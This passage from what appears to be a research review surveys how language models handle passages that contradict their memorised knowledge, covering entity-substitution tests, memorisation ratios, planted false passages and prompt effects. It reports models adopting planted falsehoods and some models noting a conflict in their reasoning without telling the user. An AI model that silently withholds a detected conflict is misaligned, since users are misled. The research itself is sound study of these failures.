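Some studies instead change a question's meaning so that the old answer becomes wrong. In *LastingBench* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of HotpotQA questions that had been rewritten to contradict the originals. The model may have memorised the originals. Work by Min and colleagues on HotpotQA suggests that it could also have used only a few words of each question, missed the change and found the old answer in the passage.

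### Writing new questions

Models cannot recognise questions written after their training, but the new questions need to be as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to arrange. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions on seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia articles and tested eight models. The new questions seemed harder than the originals but ranked the models in the same order. Lower scores on the new questions could therefore reflect their difficulty, contamination of the originals, or both. The unchanged ranking shows only that no model gained much more from contamination than the others.

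*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) added new questions to match TruthfulQA's section on misconceptions, and used them only after four tests failed to distinguish them from the originals. Many of the 20 models tested scored lower on the new questions. The close match between the two sets makes this stronger evidence that the original scores were inflated.

School and professional exams are an easier source of unseen questions, because examiners write new ones every year and try to keep the standard constant. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) used an Indian engineering entrance exam with questions that include images. On the 2025 exam, GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower than on the exams from 2019 to 2024, o3 scored 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.3 points lower. Open-weight models scored slightly higher on the 2025 exam, so it was probably not harder overall.

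These drops are small for a comparison based on 190 questions. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the standard error is about 3 points, so a 5-point gap could be due to chance. The result rules out memorisation as the main source of these models' scores, but memorisation may still have added a few points. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) likewise found no consistent drop on recent medical and dental exams, including those from 2025 and 2026.

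A model may have been trained on an exam held after its published knowledge cutoff, because the cutoff usually refers to pre-training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025 but was released in February 2026. The agent achieved its perfect score on the physics olympiad held between those dates, in July 2025, so the problems could have entered the later stages of training.

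## Replacing the answer in the passage: entity substitution

Researchers can keep an existing question and change the passage to support a different answer. A model that answers from contextual knowledge will then give the new answer, and one that answers from parametric knowledge will give the old one.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) built a version of this test that several later studies adopted. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the original passage states that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", making "Taiwan" the correct answer according to the passage, but their model still answered "Germany".

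A program makes the changes in three steps.

1. It selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and drops the rest.
2. It picks a replacement according to a rule that the researchers choose.
3. It replaces every mention of the answer in the passage and records the replacement as the new right answer. The question stays the same.

### Four kinds of substitution

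The rule in the second step determines what the test measures. Longpre and colleagues illustrate their four rules with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose passage says that Saint Peter guards the gates. They graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand. The "Fluent" column gives the percentage of replacements that fitted the passage grammatically, and the last column gives the percentage of examples in which the grader picked out the expected answer from the passage.

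| Substitution | Replacement for Saint Peter | What it tests | Fluent | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98 | 91 |
| Corpus | Mary Quant, a person who is the answer to another question | Whether the model follows the passage | 84 | 82 |
| Popularity | John Wayne, chosen by his number of Wikipedia views | Whether the fame of the new answer matters | 98 | 87 |
| Alias | Simon Peter, another name for the same person | Whether a harmless change causes errors | 86 | 80 |
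| Type swap | the United Nations | Whether the model resists nonsense | 16 | – |

Most of the results below come from corpus substitution. The graders found the expected answer in 82% of the substituted passages, compared with 91% of the originals. As a rough benchmark, a model that read as well as the graders would give the new answer to about 90% (82/91) of the questions it had answered correctly before the substitution.

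### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly, by exact match, with the original passage. Otherwise a wrong answer after the change might only mean that the question was too hard. Let p<sub>o</sub> be the share of altered items on which the model gives the original answer, and p<sub>s</sub> the share on which it gives the substitute. The memorisation ratio is

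M<sub>R</sub> = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. Suppose a model gives the original answer to 200 of 1,000 altered items, the substitute to 480 and something else to 320. Its ratio is 200 / (200 + 480), or 29%. It followed the passage on only 48% of the items, although the ratio might suggest 71%. A model with 20 original answers, 48 substitutes and 932 other answers would have the same ratio.

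The invented figures are close to real ones. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) summarises the earlier result for a T5 model, which gave the original answer in 17% of cases and the substitute in 47%. The ratio, which is the original answers' share of those two combined, was 27%. The remaining 36% of answers matched neither.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers. Almost half were inventions that did not appear in the passage. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird", although it had correctly answered "The Crazy Chicken" before the change. Another 17.5% were unrelated phrases from the passage. A fifth were forms of the original or substitute answer that exact match had rejected, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

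Some of the instability occurs without any contradiction. Alias substitution replaces the answer with another name for the same entity, as with "Simon Peter" and "Saint Peter", yet at least 15% of answers matched neither name. Strict marking caused part of this too, since 40% of a sample of these answers were variants of the original name.

### When models repeat the original answer

For their main experiments, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on Natural Questions, pairing each question with the passage that a search program ranked highest. For testing, they gave the models a passage known to contain the answer, in its original or altered form.

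Overlap with the training data made the largest difference. The ratio was 29.5% on training questions and 27.1% on development questions whose answers also occurred in training, but only 1.5% on development questions with new answers. A second model, fine-tuned on news questions from NewsQA, repeated the original answer in up to 75% of cases. The parametric knowledge that conflicted with the passage therefore came mostly from fine-tuning. An ordinary test set cannot expose this shortcut, because the remembered answer and the passage normally agree.

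The 1.5% shows that knowledge from pre-training seldom overrode the passage, but not how often the model ignored the passage and recalled a wrong answer. The count includes only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. If the correct answer never occurred in fine-tuning, any answer the model recalls from fine-tuning is wrong even with the original passage, so the question is excluded.

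Larger models repeated the original answer more often. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on the training questions and on development questions with familiar answers. Larger models may give less weight to passages, or they may simply remember more answers. The test requires a model to answer correctly with the original passage but doesn't check whether it can do so without it, so a small model may follow the altered passage only because it never knew the original answer.

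Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, largely ruled out the second explanation. They tested two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters, using only TriviaQA questions that all five pre-trained models could answer without a passage. The larger models still followed altered passages less often. The result does not show why, because larger models may have memorised the same facts more strongly. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) report in *Memory vs. Context?* that the association with size persists in newer models, though its strength varies between model families.

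Longpre and colleagues also trained models on passages that the search program had ranked lower, which were less likely to contain the answer. The memorisation ratio rose as fewer training passages contained the answer, and it was lowest when the passages were known to contain it. This is probably because, when a training passage lacks the answer, the model can produce it only from memory, and fine-tuning rewards the model for doing so.

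Li and colleagues found the same effect by cleaning up the training data. After standard fine-tuning, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters gave the substitute answer for 15% of altered passages, and the larger T5 model did so for 37%. The researchers then stopped requiring the correct answer when a passage didn't contain it, and left out TriviaQA, whose passages came from a search program. The figures rose to 52% for PaLM and 69% for T5, although neither model had trained on any altered passages.

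Extractive models can only mark words in the passage, so they cannot answer "Germany" once it has been replaced. This guarantees a memorisation ratio near zero, so such a ratio is not evidence that the model reads the passage. A RoBERTa model had a ratio close to zero, but it gave neither the original answer nor the substitute for at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the change. On NewsQA, which it had not trained on, the figure was 27%. In a sample of these answers, 65% were unrelated phrases from the passage.

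### Famous and absurd replacements

The choice of replacement also affects the result. Longpre and colleagues divided people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, into five bands by monthly Wikipedia views, and substituted a person from each band. When the original answer had occurred in training, the model was more likely to answer with the replacement if that person was famous than if they were obscure. Fame made less difference when the original answer had not occurred in training.

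With type swaps, the model often kept the original answer if that answer was a date or number, and did so at least 83% of the time when text replaced it. Rejecting "the United Nations" as the year of an event is sensible, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that such models may have some accidental protection against planted misinformation. But this protection evidently depends on the model remembering an answer, since the ratio was low for every combination of types when the original answer had not occurred in training.

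Even an ordinary corpus substitution can be absurd. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which "Heartbreak Hotel" became the answer to a question about which team the Lions had played on Thanksgiving. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) makes the related objection that the rest of the passage still fits the original entity after a substitution, which gives a model evidence against the new one. In the Taiwan passage, for instance, the date of the declaration of war is still the date for Germany.

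If this objection is right, a model that repeats the original answer may have read the passage and rejected it. Memory would still be part of the explanation, because the date helps only a reader who already knows when the United States declared war on Germany. Awkward passages alone can't explain the results either, because the same procedure altered the passages for familiar and new answers, yet the ratio was 27.1% for familiar answers and 1.5% for new ones.

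Jeripity Venkata also overstates the original finding, reporting that models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, 47% of answers followed the passage and 17% repeated the original answer.

Replacing every name and number consistently avoids a mismatch between the new answer and the rest of the passage. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models this way. Accuracy fell, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions were the original answer. These percentages are shares of errors, so they are not comparable with the memorisation ratio.

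A system might also decline to answer when it is less confident than usual. Longpre and colleagues found that, on the training questions, the model's confidence fell after substitution in 74% of cases. The drop was most common when the model gave neither the original answer nor the substitute (87%) and least common when it repeated the original (63%). A confidence threshold would therefore be worst at catching errors caused by memorization.

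### Training on altered passages

If models learn to answer from memory because their training passages are unreliable, training them on altered passages as well might teach them to use the passage. Longpre and colleagues made a corpus-substituted copy of every retrieved training passage that contained the answer and added the copies to the training data, which grew by a quarter. The table shows the model's results before and after this change, in per cent. The ratios were measured on altered passages and the exact-match scores on original ones.

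| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, familiar answers | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, new answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

Memorisation almost disappeared. Exact match rose by 7.1 points on questions with new answers and by 4.4 points on NewsQA, but fell on the training questions. The published table lists this fall as 5.0 points, although the scores in the same table differ by 6.0. The fall would be expected if some of the earlier score came from recalling the answers.

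The gain on new answers is the most interesting result, because the memorisation ratio was already 1.5% and could hardly fall further. The gain makes sense if the original model had often recalled a wrong answer from fine-tuning, since that error is not counted in the ratio.

The altered answers may not account for the whole drop in memorisation. Every added passage contains its answer, so adding them also made the training passages more reliable on average, which lowers memorisation by itself. Still, Li and colleagues used a similar remedy and attribute most of their improvement to the altered passages. With this remedy, the largest PaLM model followed altered passages 24 times as often as after standard fine-tuning. They also trained it to give its own earlier answer when a passage was irrelevant, so that it would not learn to follow whatever text it received.

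A model trained on false passages might learn the falsehoods. In one altered training passage used by Li and colleagues, Warsaw Pact officials dissolve their alliance in Russia, when in fact they did so in Hungary. The researchers asked the trained models the same questions without the passages. The training had taught the models to use passages, but it barely changed how often they gave the false answers from memory. The rate rose from 6.6% to 6.8% for the larger T5 and from 0.6% to 0.7% for the largest PaLM.

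### Models that read many passages

Longpre and colleagues trained their T5 models on one passage per question to study reading separately from search, but the best systems of the time used many more. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with FiD, which is also built on T5 but reads up to 100 retrieved passages together. They replaced the answer in every retrieved passage that mentioned it. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, in per cent, with the earlier T5 result in the first row. The "Neither" column is calculated by subtraction.

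| Passages in training / in testing | Answer is in retrieved passages | Original | Substitute | Neither | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | – | 17 | 47 | 36 | 27 |
| 1 / 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 / 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 / 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 / 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 / 1 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 27.6 | 1.5 |

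With 100 passages, the ratio was 3.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models rely almost entirely on the passages when the search program is good. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the number of passages.

The model in the last row was trained with 100 passages per question and tested with one, and its ratio was only 1.5%. A model can therefore follow a single passage, provided it was trained with passages that usually contained the answer. The passages contained the answer for 88.7% of questions when there were 100 of them, but for only 48.5% when there was one. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found about poor retrieval. The two studies disagree mainly about how common memorisation is in practice, because they trained their models under different conditions.

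Retrieval quality isn't the whole explanation. One passage contained the answer more often on TriviaQA (67.1% of questions) than on Natural Questions, but the memorisation ratio on TriviaQA was 34.8%, and it was still 8.5% with 100 passages. The two single-passage results on Natural Questions also differ (27% and 14.1%), perhaps because the studies used different versions of the dataset. Chen and colleagues expect memorisation to be more common in models with much more parametric knowledge than theirs.

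The "Neither" column further qualifies the conclusion. The model trained and tested on 20 passages gave the substitute answer only half the time, although its ratio was only 2.0% and it had answered every test question correctly before the change. Some of its other answers were probably correct in a different form, as in the earlier sample, but strict marking is unlikely to explain them all.

### Passages that disagree

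Memory had more influence when only some passages changed. In Natural Questions, about 17 of the 100 retrieved passages mention the answer on average. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of those, the model gave the original answer to 52% of questions and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers conclude that models use parametric knowledge to break ties between passages.

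Odd replacements may account for part of this preference. The comparison is clearest on questions whose original answer did not occur in fine-tuning. Their memorisation ratio was 62% with random replacements and 55% when the replacement was a valid answer to another reading of the same question. The 55% figure is close to an even split, but it comes from only about 100 questions.

The model also relied mostly on a few passages. Altering the quarter of passages containing the answer that ranked highest in the search changed about 30% of its answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter. Its confidence was a poor guide to disagreement. On Natural Questions, its confidence in the correct answer fell in only about half of cases, whether the researchers altered a quarter of the passages or all of them.

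A model can also have a low memorisation ratio and still comprehend poorly. In a second test, Chen and colleagues left the answer in place but changed the verb so that the passage no longer supported it. One question asks when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division. The original passage said that the 1995 Bills won it, and altered versions said that they "did not win", "might win" or "will win".

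Even when the researchers had changed every sentence containing the answer, the 100-passage model repeated the original answer to 71% of questions after a negation and 87% after a change to the future tense. It more likely copied these answers than recalled them, because it seldom gave the original answer when the passages did not contain it. The model had apparently picked a phrase of the right type from a familiar-looking sentence, much as BiDAF did when Jia and Liang added distracting sentences. Entity substitution cannot detect this shortcut because a model that copies whatever name is in the right place will give the substitute answer, which counts as a success.

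### A model that gives both answers

Following the passage is not always best, since passages can be wrong or out of date. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory, so that a user could see when they differ. They used four kinds of training example. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, these are:

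- **Original passage:** both answers are "Ukraine".
- **Altered passage, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine":** the contextual answer is "Brazil" and the parametric answer "Ukraine".
- **Empty passage:** the contextual answer is "unanswerable" and the parametric answer "Ukraine".
- **Random passage:** the same two answers as for an empty passage.

The table compares versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5 on Natural Questions, in per cent. The first two columns of figures give the accuracy of the contextual answer. The third gives the share of random passages that the model correctly classified as unanswerable. The last shows how often the two answers were identical when the passage was altered, and lower is better.

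| Training examples | Original passage | Altered passage | Random passage | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only, one answer | 79.3 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Original and altered | 80.4 | 76.9 | – | 92.5 |
| Original, empty and random | 80.2 | 64.6 | 35.6 | 99.7 |
| All four kinds | 78.1 | 84.9 | 99.5 | 18.5 |

Only the model trained on all four kinds of example learned to separate the contextual answer from the parametric one. In one test item, the altered passage says that John Locke sculpted the Pietà and painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling. The model gave "John Locke" as the contextual answer and "Michelangelo" as the parametric one. Asking for two answers did not itself make the model follow the passage more closely. A version trained on all four kinds to give a single answer scored 85.0% on altered passages, practically the same as the two-answer version.

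The full model did better on altered passages than on the originals, which is odd because the questions were the same. Neeman and colleagues suspect that substituted text is slightly unnatural and that the model may have detected this. If so, training on substitutions taught it a new shortcut of picking the name that looks out of place. They consider this a minor problem because the difference is small. Scoring may also have contributed. The program inserts the substitute in a single form, while an original answer can appear in several, and some of the full model's apparent errors were answers such as "Napoleon" where the reference had "Napoleon Bonaparte".

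The separation was incomplete too. A purely parametric answer would not depend on the passage, but the full model's parametric answers were correct for 44.7% of questions with an altered passage and only 31.1% with an empty one. The altered passage probably gives hints, since a text about the Pietà points to Michelangelo even without his name. Errors also passed from one answer to the other. When a passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both answers.

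Much of what the model recalled came from fine-tuning, as in the study by Longpre and colleagues. With an empty passage, its parametric answers were 31.1% accurate overall but 7.4% accurate on questions whose answers had not occurred in the training set. Such questions are probably harder for any model, but one trained to answer without passages reached 9.8% on them. The parametric answers are therefore a limited guide to what T5 had learned in pre-training.

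## Large language models when the passage contradicts their knowledge

Altered passages mostly conflicted with answers T5 had learned in fine-tuning, whereas they conflict with what large language models learned in their general training. Entity substitution is a weak test of how a large language model handles this conflict, because the rest of the passage still fits the original answer and the model may never have known that answer.

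### A coherent passage against a known belief

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems by first recording the model's answer to a question and then writing a passage that contradicted it. The procedure works as follows for a question about who is chief scientist of Google DeepMind.

1. The model answers without a passage ("Demis Hassabis") and writes a short text giving the background to its answer. The researchers drop the question if the model says it doesn't know.
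2. A program replaces the answer with another of the same type ("Jeff Dean"), and ChatGPT writes a new passage in support of the replacement.
3. A natural language inference model checks that each text supports its answer.
4. The model answers again with its own text as the passage. If its answer changes, its belief was not firm, and the researchers drop the question.

In one of their name-swap examples, the passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. A passage written from scratch has no leftover clues like the monument, so a model that rejects it has to rely on its own knowledge.

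Xie and colleagues tested eight models on PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models chose between their own answer, the replacement answer and "uncertain". They usually gave up their own answer when the passage was coherent. They often kept it when a name had been swapped, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were especially likely to do so.

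The researchers also varied how many passages supported each side. The table gives the memorisation ratio on PopQA as a percentage, excluding "uncertain" answers. The column headings show how many of the passages supported the model's original belief.

| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 99.8 |
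| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 96.0 |

Xie and colleagues describe the middle columns as "strong confirmation bias". The term is harsh, since a reader has no reason to abandon a prior belief when the evidence is evenly balanced. ChatGPT also kept its belief less than half the time with one passage on each side. The description better fits GPT-4, which kept its belief in 50.3% of cases even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. The order of the passages also mattered, which is harder to defend. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its belief in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last.

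Coherence may not be the only reason the new passages worked. One states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the French government's website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. A name swap adds no such invented evidence, so the comparison does not separate the effect of coherence from that of emphasis.

Models that followed the passage were not always misled. GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrongly without a passage, and Xie and colleagues kept models' wrong beliefs in the test, so some of the contradicting passages were true. The prompt also told models to answer from the passage, which the researchers' conclusion that models are easily deceived does not take into account.

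### What newer models do with a contradicting statement

Two small open-weight models now follow most swapped passages as well. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, report that Qwen3-8B favoured the passage's answer on 88% of items from NQ-Swap, which uses entity substitution, and on 98% of items from the dataset by Xie and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 83% and 96%. The study compared the probabilities each model assigned to two given answers. The models did not write their own answers, so this method would miss the invented answers that were so common with T5. The two datasets also contain different questions, so coherence may not explain the whole gap between them.

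A single sentence can be enough to make a model give a false answer. Jeripity Venkata put a one-sentence false claim before each of 450 PopQA questions, without any instruction about which source to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A bare claim has no supporting evidence, but it also has no leftover details that contradict it, which may matter more than having a persuasive text.

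Models generally followed the false claim less often if they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In that condition, Claude followed it in 85.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 84.0% and DeepSeek V3 in 53.4%, while Gemini's rate hardly changed, at 96.0%. Claude followed the false claim on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed.

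A model has little reason to reject a claim about something it doesn't know, and the five models in this study answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own. But ignorance doesn't explain GPT-5.5's behaviour. In a single-prompt version of the test that restated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false claim 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong. Llama 4 Maverick followed the claim less often when its earlier answer had been right (57%) than when it had been wrong (83%).

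The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the real one, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and also tested five other kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the remembered answer for 30% of capitals, 58% of official languages and 7% of company founders. Changing only the form of the question shifted Qwen3-14B's rate on capitals by up to 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80.

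Some rates were low because the models did not know the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for instance, could not name the author of any book, even without a false claim in the prompt. Capitals and official languages are a better test because all but the smallest models knew at least 85% of them.

Post-training had no consistent effect either. On questions about capitals, it made the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely to give the remembered answer, but the instruction-trained versions of Ministral 3 were 41 points more likely to give it than the base versions.

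These experiments also complicate the explanation based on coherence. Replacing the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models favour the false answer more, by a median of 19 points. But adding unrelated text about plant cells had a similar effect on some models. Placing about 128 tokens of it between the claim and the question raised the rate at which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia chose the false capital from 29% to 93%. In other families, the same text sometimes lowered this rate, by as much as 39 points. For some models, part of the apparent persuasion may be a reaction to a longer prompt.

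### Facts that change or are disputed

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts that stay the same, facts that change over time and facts that depend on a point of view. Passages shifted the models' answers more on fixed facts than on changing or disputed ones, although a model has probably seen several answers to questions of the last two kinds and might be expected to change its answer more easily. How changeable a fact was predicted the size of the shift better than how famous it was. If this holds for current models, retrieval works less well for changing facts than for fixed ones, even though a passage is most useful when a fact has changed since the model's training.

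Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry. The number of edits had no effect after controlling for fame, but this is weak evidence against Augenstein's result. PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit count covers the subject's whole entry, not just the fact being asked about.

Augenstein also warns against treating artificial conflicts as typical. When her group studied how models use text retrieved for fact-checking, the text rarely contradicted the model's knowledge, and models rejected it less often than in artificial tests. Conflict experiments therefore measure what a model does when a conflict arises, not how often a deployed system fails.

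### The same false passage under different instructions

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) held the passages fixed and changed the instructions. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one that did not settle the question. Each model also answered without a passage, to show what it already knew. 1,827 of the questions concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events after the cutoffs, and the models knew at most 10% of these.

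The two most important prompts are "Baseline" and "Verify". "Baseline" tells the model that the passage may be wrong and instructs it to give the answer it believes correct if the passage contradicts its knowledge. "Verify" instructs the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, to base its answer mainly on the passage if so, and to decline to answer if not. The table gives results for the earlier events, in per cent.

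| Model | False passage, planted answer given: Baseline | Verify | True passage, right answer given: Baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |

The Verify prompt, which tells models to check the passage and give it priority, made them more likely to accept a false one. The check covers relevance, sufficiency and consistency, and a fluent false passage can pass on all three. To separate the effects of the two instructions, Lai and Huang tested more prompts on 902 of the later questions. Giving the passage priority without asking for a check raised the rate at which o4-mini gave the planted answer from 82.3% to 97.3%, and the rate was slightly lower with Verify, at 95.6%. The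 other four models tested also gave the planted answer more often when the prompt gave the passage priority, and less often when it also asked for a check. The priority instruction was therefore probably the cause, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

The Baseline figures are a clearer sign of trouble, because that prompt asks for the answer the model believes. Of the 1,825 questions with complete data, GPT-5.1 could not answer 403 by itself, so adopting the planted answer was sometimes reasonable. But it gave the planted answer to about 780. Even if those included all 403, it replaced a correct answer with the planted one on at least 376 of the 1,422 questions it could answer by itself, or about a quarter.

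The right-hand columns suggest a flaw in the materials. Under Verify, every model gave the planted answer to false passages more often than it gave the right answer to true ones. For GPT-5.1, almost all the answers lost on true passages became refusals. Models that knew the events should have shown the opposite pattern. They did not, possibly because the false passages state their answers more plainly, since the automatic check on a true passage required only that it contain the answer's words. Gemini also marked the answers, and no person reviewed its decisions. These problems affect comparisons between true and false passages more than comparisons between prompts, which use the same passages.

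Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 546 of the 552 questions on which it had replaced a right answer with the planted one under Verify. Accuracy on true passages changed by less than a percentage point in every model. The warning helps much less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and o4-mini still gave the planted answer to 75.2% of the 902 later questions. The experiment also provides little evidence about facts that have changed since training, where a rule to distrust contradicting passages would do the most harm.

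Jeripity Venkata found an even larger effect of instructions by testing five models on 100 PopQA questions, each paired with the same false sentence under two prompts. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each gave it 5 times in 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash 6 times, Llama 4 Maverick 41 times and DeepSeek V3 63 times. The published rates for this second prompt are higher because they leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's remembered answer. About half of Gemini's answers were of this kind, so it did not always give the remembered answer when it rejected the false one.

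### Which source should win

Conflict tests differ in what they count as a correct answer. Longpre and colleagues counted the substituted answer as correct, and FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark, also rewards answers that agree with a counterfactual passage. FutureBench counts the same behaviour as an error. A model that always copied the passage would therefore score well on some tests and poorly on others.

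One FutureBench question asks which caucus Representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. The true answer is the America First Caucus, but the false passage gives the name as the Freedom First Caucus. Which answer a model should give depends on the instruction.

| Instruction | Right reply to the false passage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passage | Freedom First Caucus | Answering from memory |
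| Give the true answer | America First Caucus | Copying the passage |
| Point out any conflict | America First Caucus, noting that the passage gives another name | Giving either name without comment |

The case for following the passage is that the user may have newer or better information than the model. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 and Spain in 2026. A model trained between the two finals should accept a passage that names Spain as champion. Documents may also describe fiction, hypothetical cases or a company's private rules, where general knowledge is irrelevant.

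The argument against always following the passage is that it may be mistaken or planted. Someone who asks a medical question and unknowingly supplies a faulty document presumably wants a true answer, so a model fails them if it repeats the error despite having learned the correct answer in training. On this view, a high memorisation ratio can be a good result, provided the memorised answers are true.

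Both sides describe a real skill, and an experiment can test for either if the prompt specifies which one to use. The result from one prompt can't separate the skill from a fixed habit. A model that always copies from the document would score perfectly when told to use only the document, but it would also copy 100% of the time under the opposite instruction, where GPT-5.5 copied 5% of the time. The change between the two prompts is therefore better evidence than either figure alone. It shows that GPT-5.5 could use either source when instructed, and that DeepSeek V3 mostly could not set the passage aside. It does not show much reading ability, because copying a name from a one-sentence document requires very little of it. The altered verbs that Chen and colleagues used with FiD would be a harder test.

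Most users don't say whether to trust the passage or the model's own knowledge. The safest reply is then to point out the conflict, so that the user can see both answers and choose. DisentQA did something similar by training T5 to always give two answers. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether current models mention a conflict unprompted. They selected 86 MMLU-Pro questions on psychology, economics and health that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a document supporting the most plausible wrong option for each question.

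In a multiple-choice version with encyclopaedia-style documents, the models chose the document's answer in most cases. Luo and colleagues also ran two existing sets of conflict questions. Across all the material, only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned one most often. Replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes noted it and chose the document's answer anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation written for the user, so they sometimes detected a conflict without reporting it.

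The researchers then placed the documents in realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Across the five models, nearly all replies flagged the false claim when the documents were least plausible, but only about 25% did when they were most plausible and users would be least likely to notice the error themselves.

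Frequent warnings may also include false alarms. The models occasionally reported conflicts in a control condition with documents based on the correct answers, although some of these reports may have identified real errors introduced by the model that wrote the documents. Language models judged how plausible the documents were and whether each reply mentioned a conflict, so the exact rates depend on those judgements.

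### Graders that override the reference answer

A language model that marks answers against a reference should follow the reference, even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 models do this. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, either another answer of the same type from the dataset or a plausible alternative written by GPT-5. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement, and each model marked both against each reference in turn.

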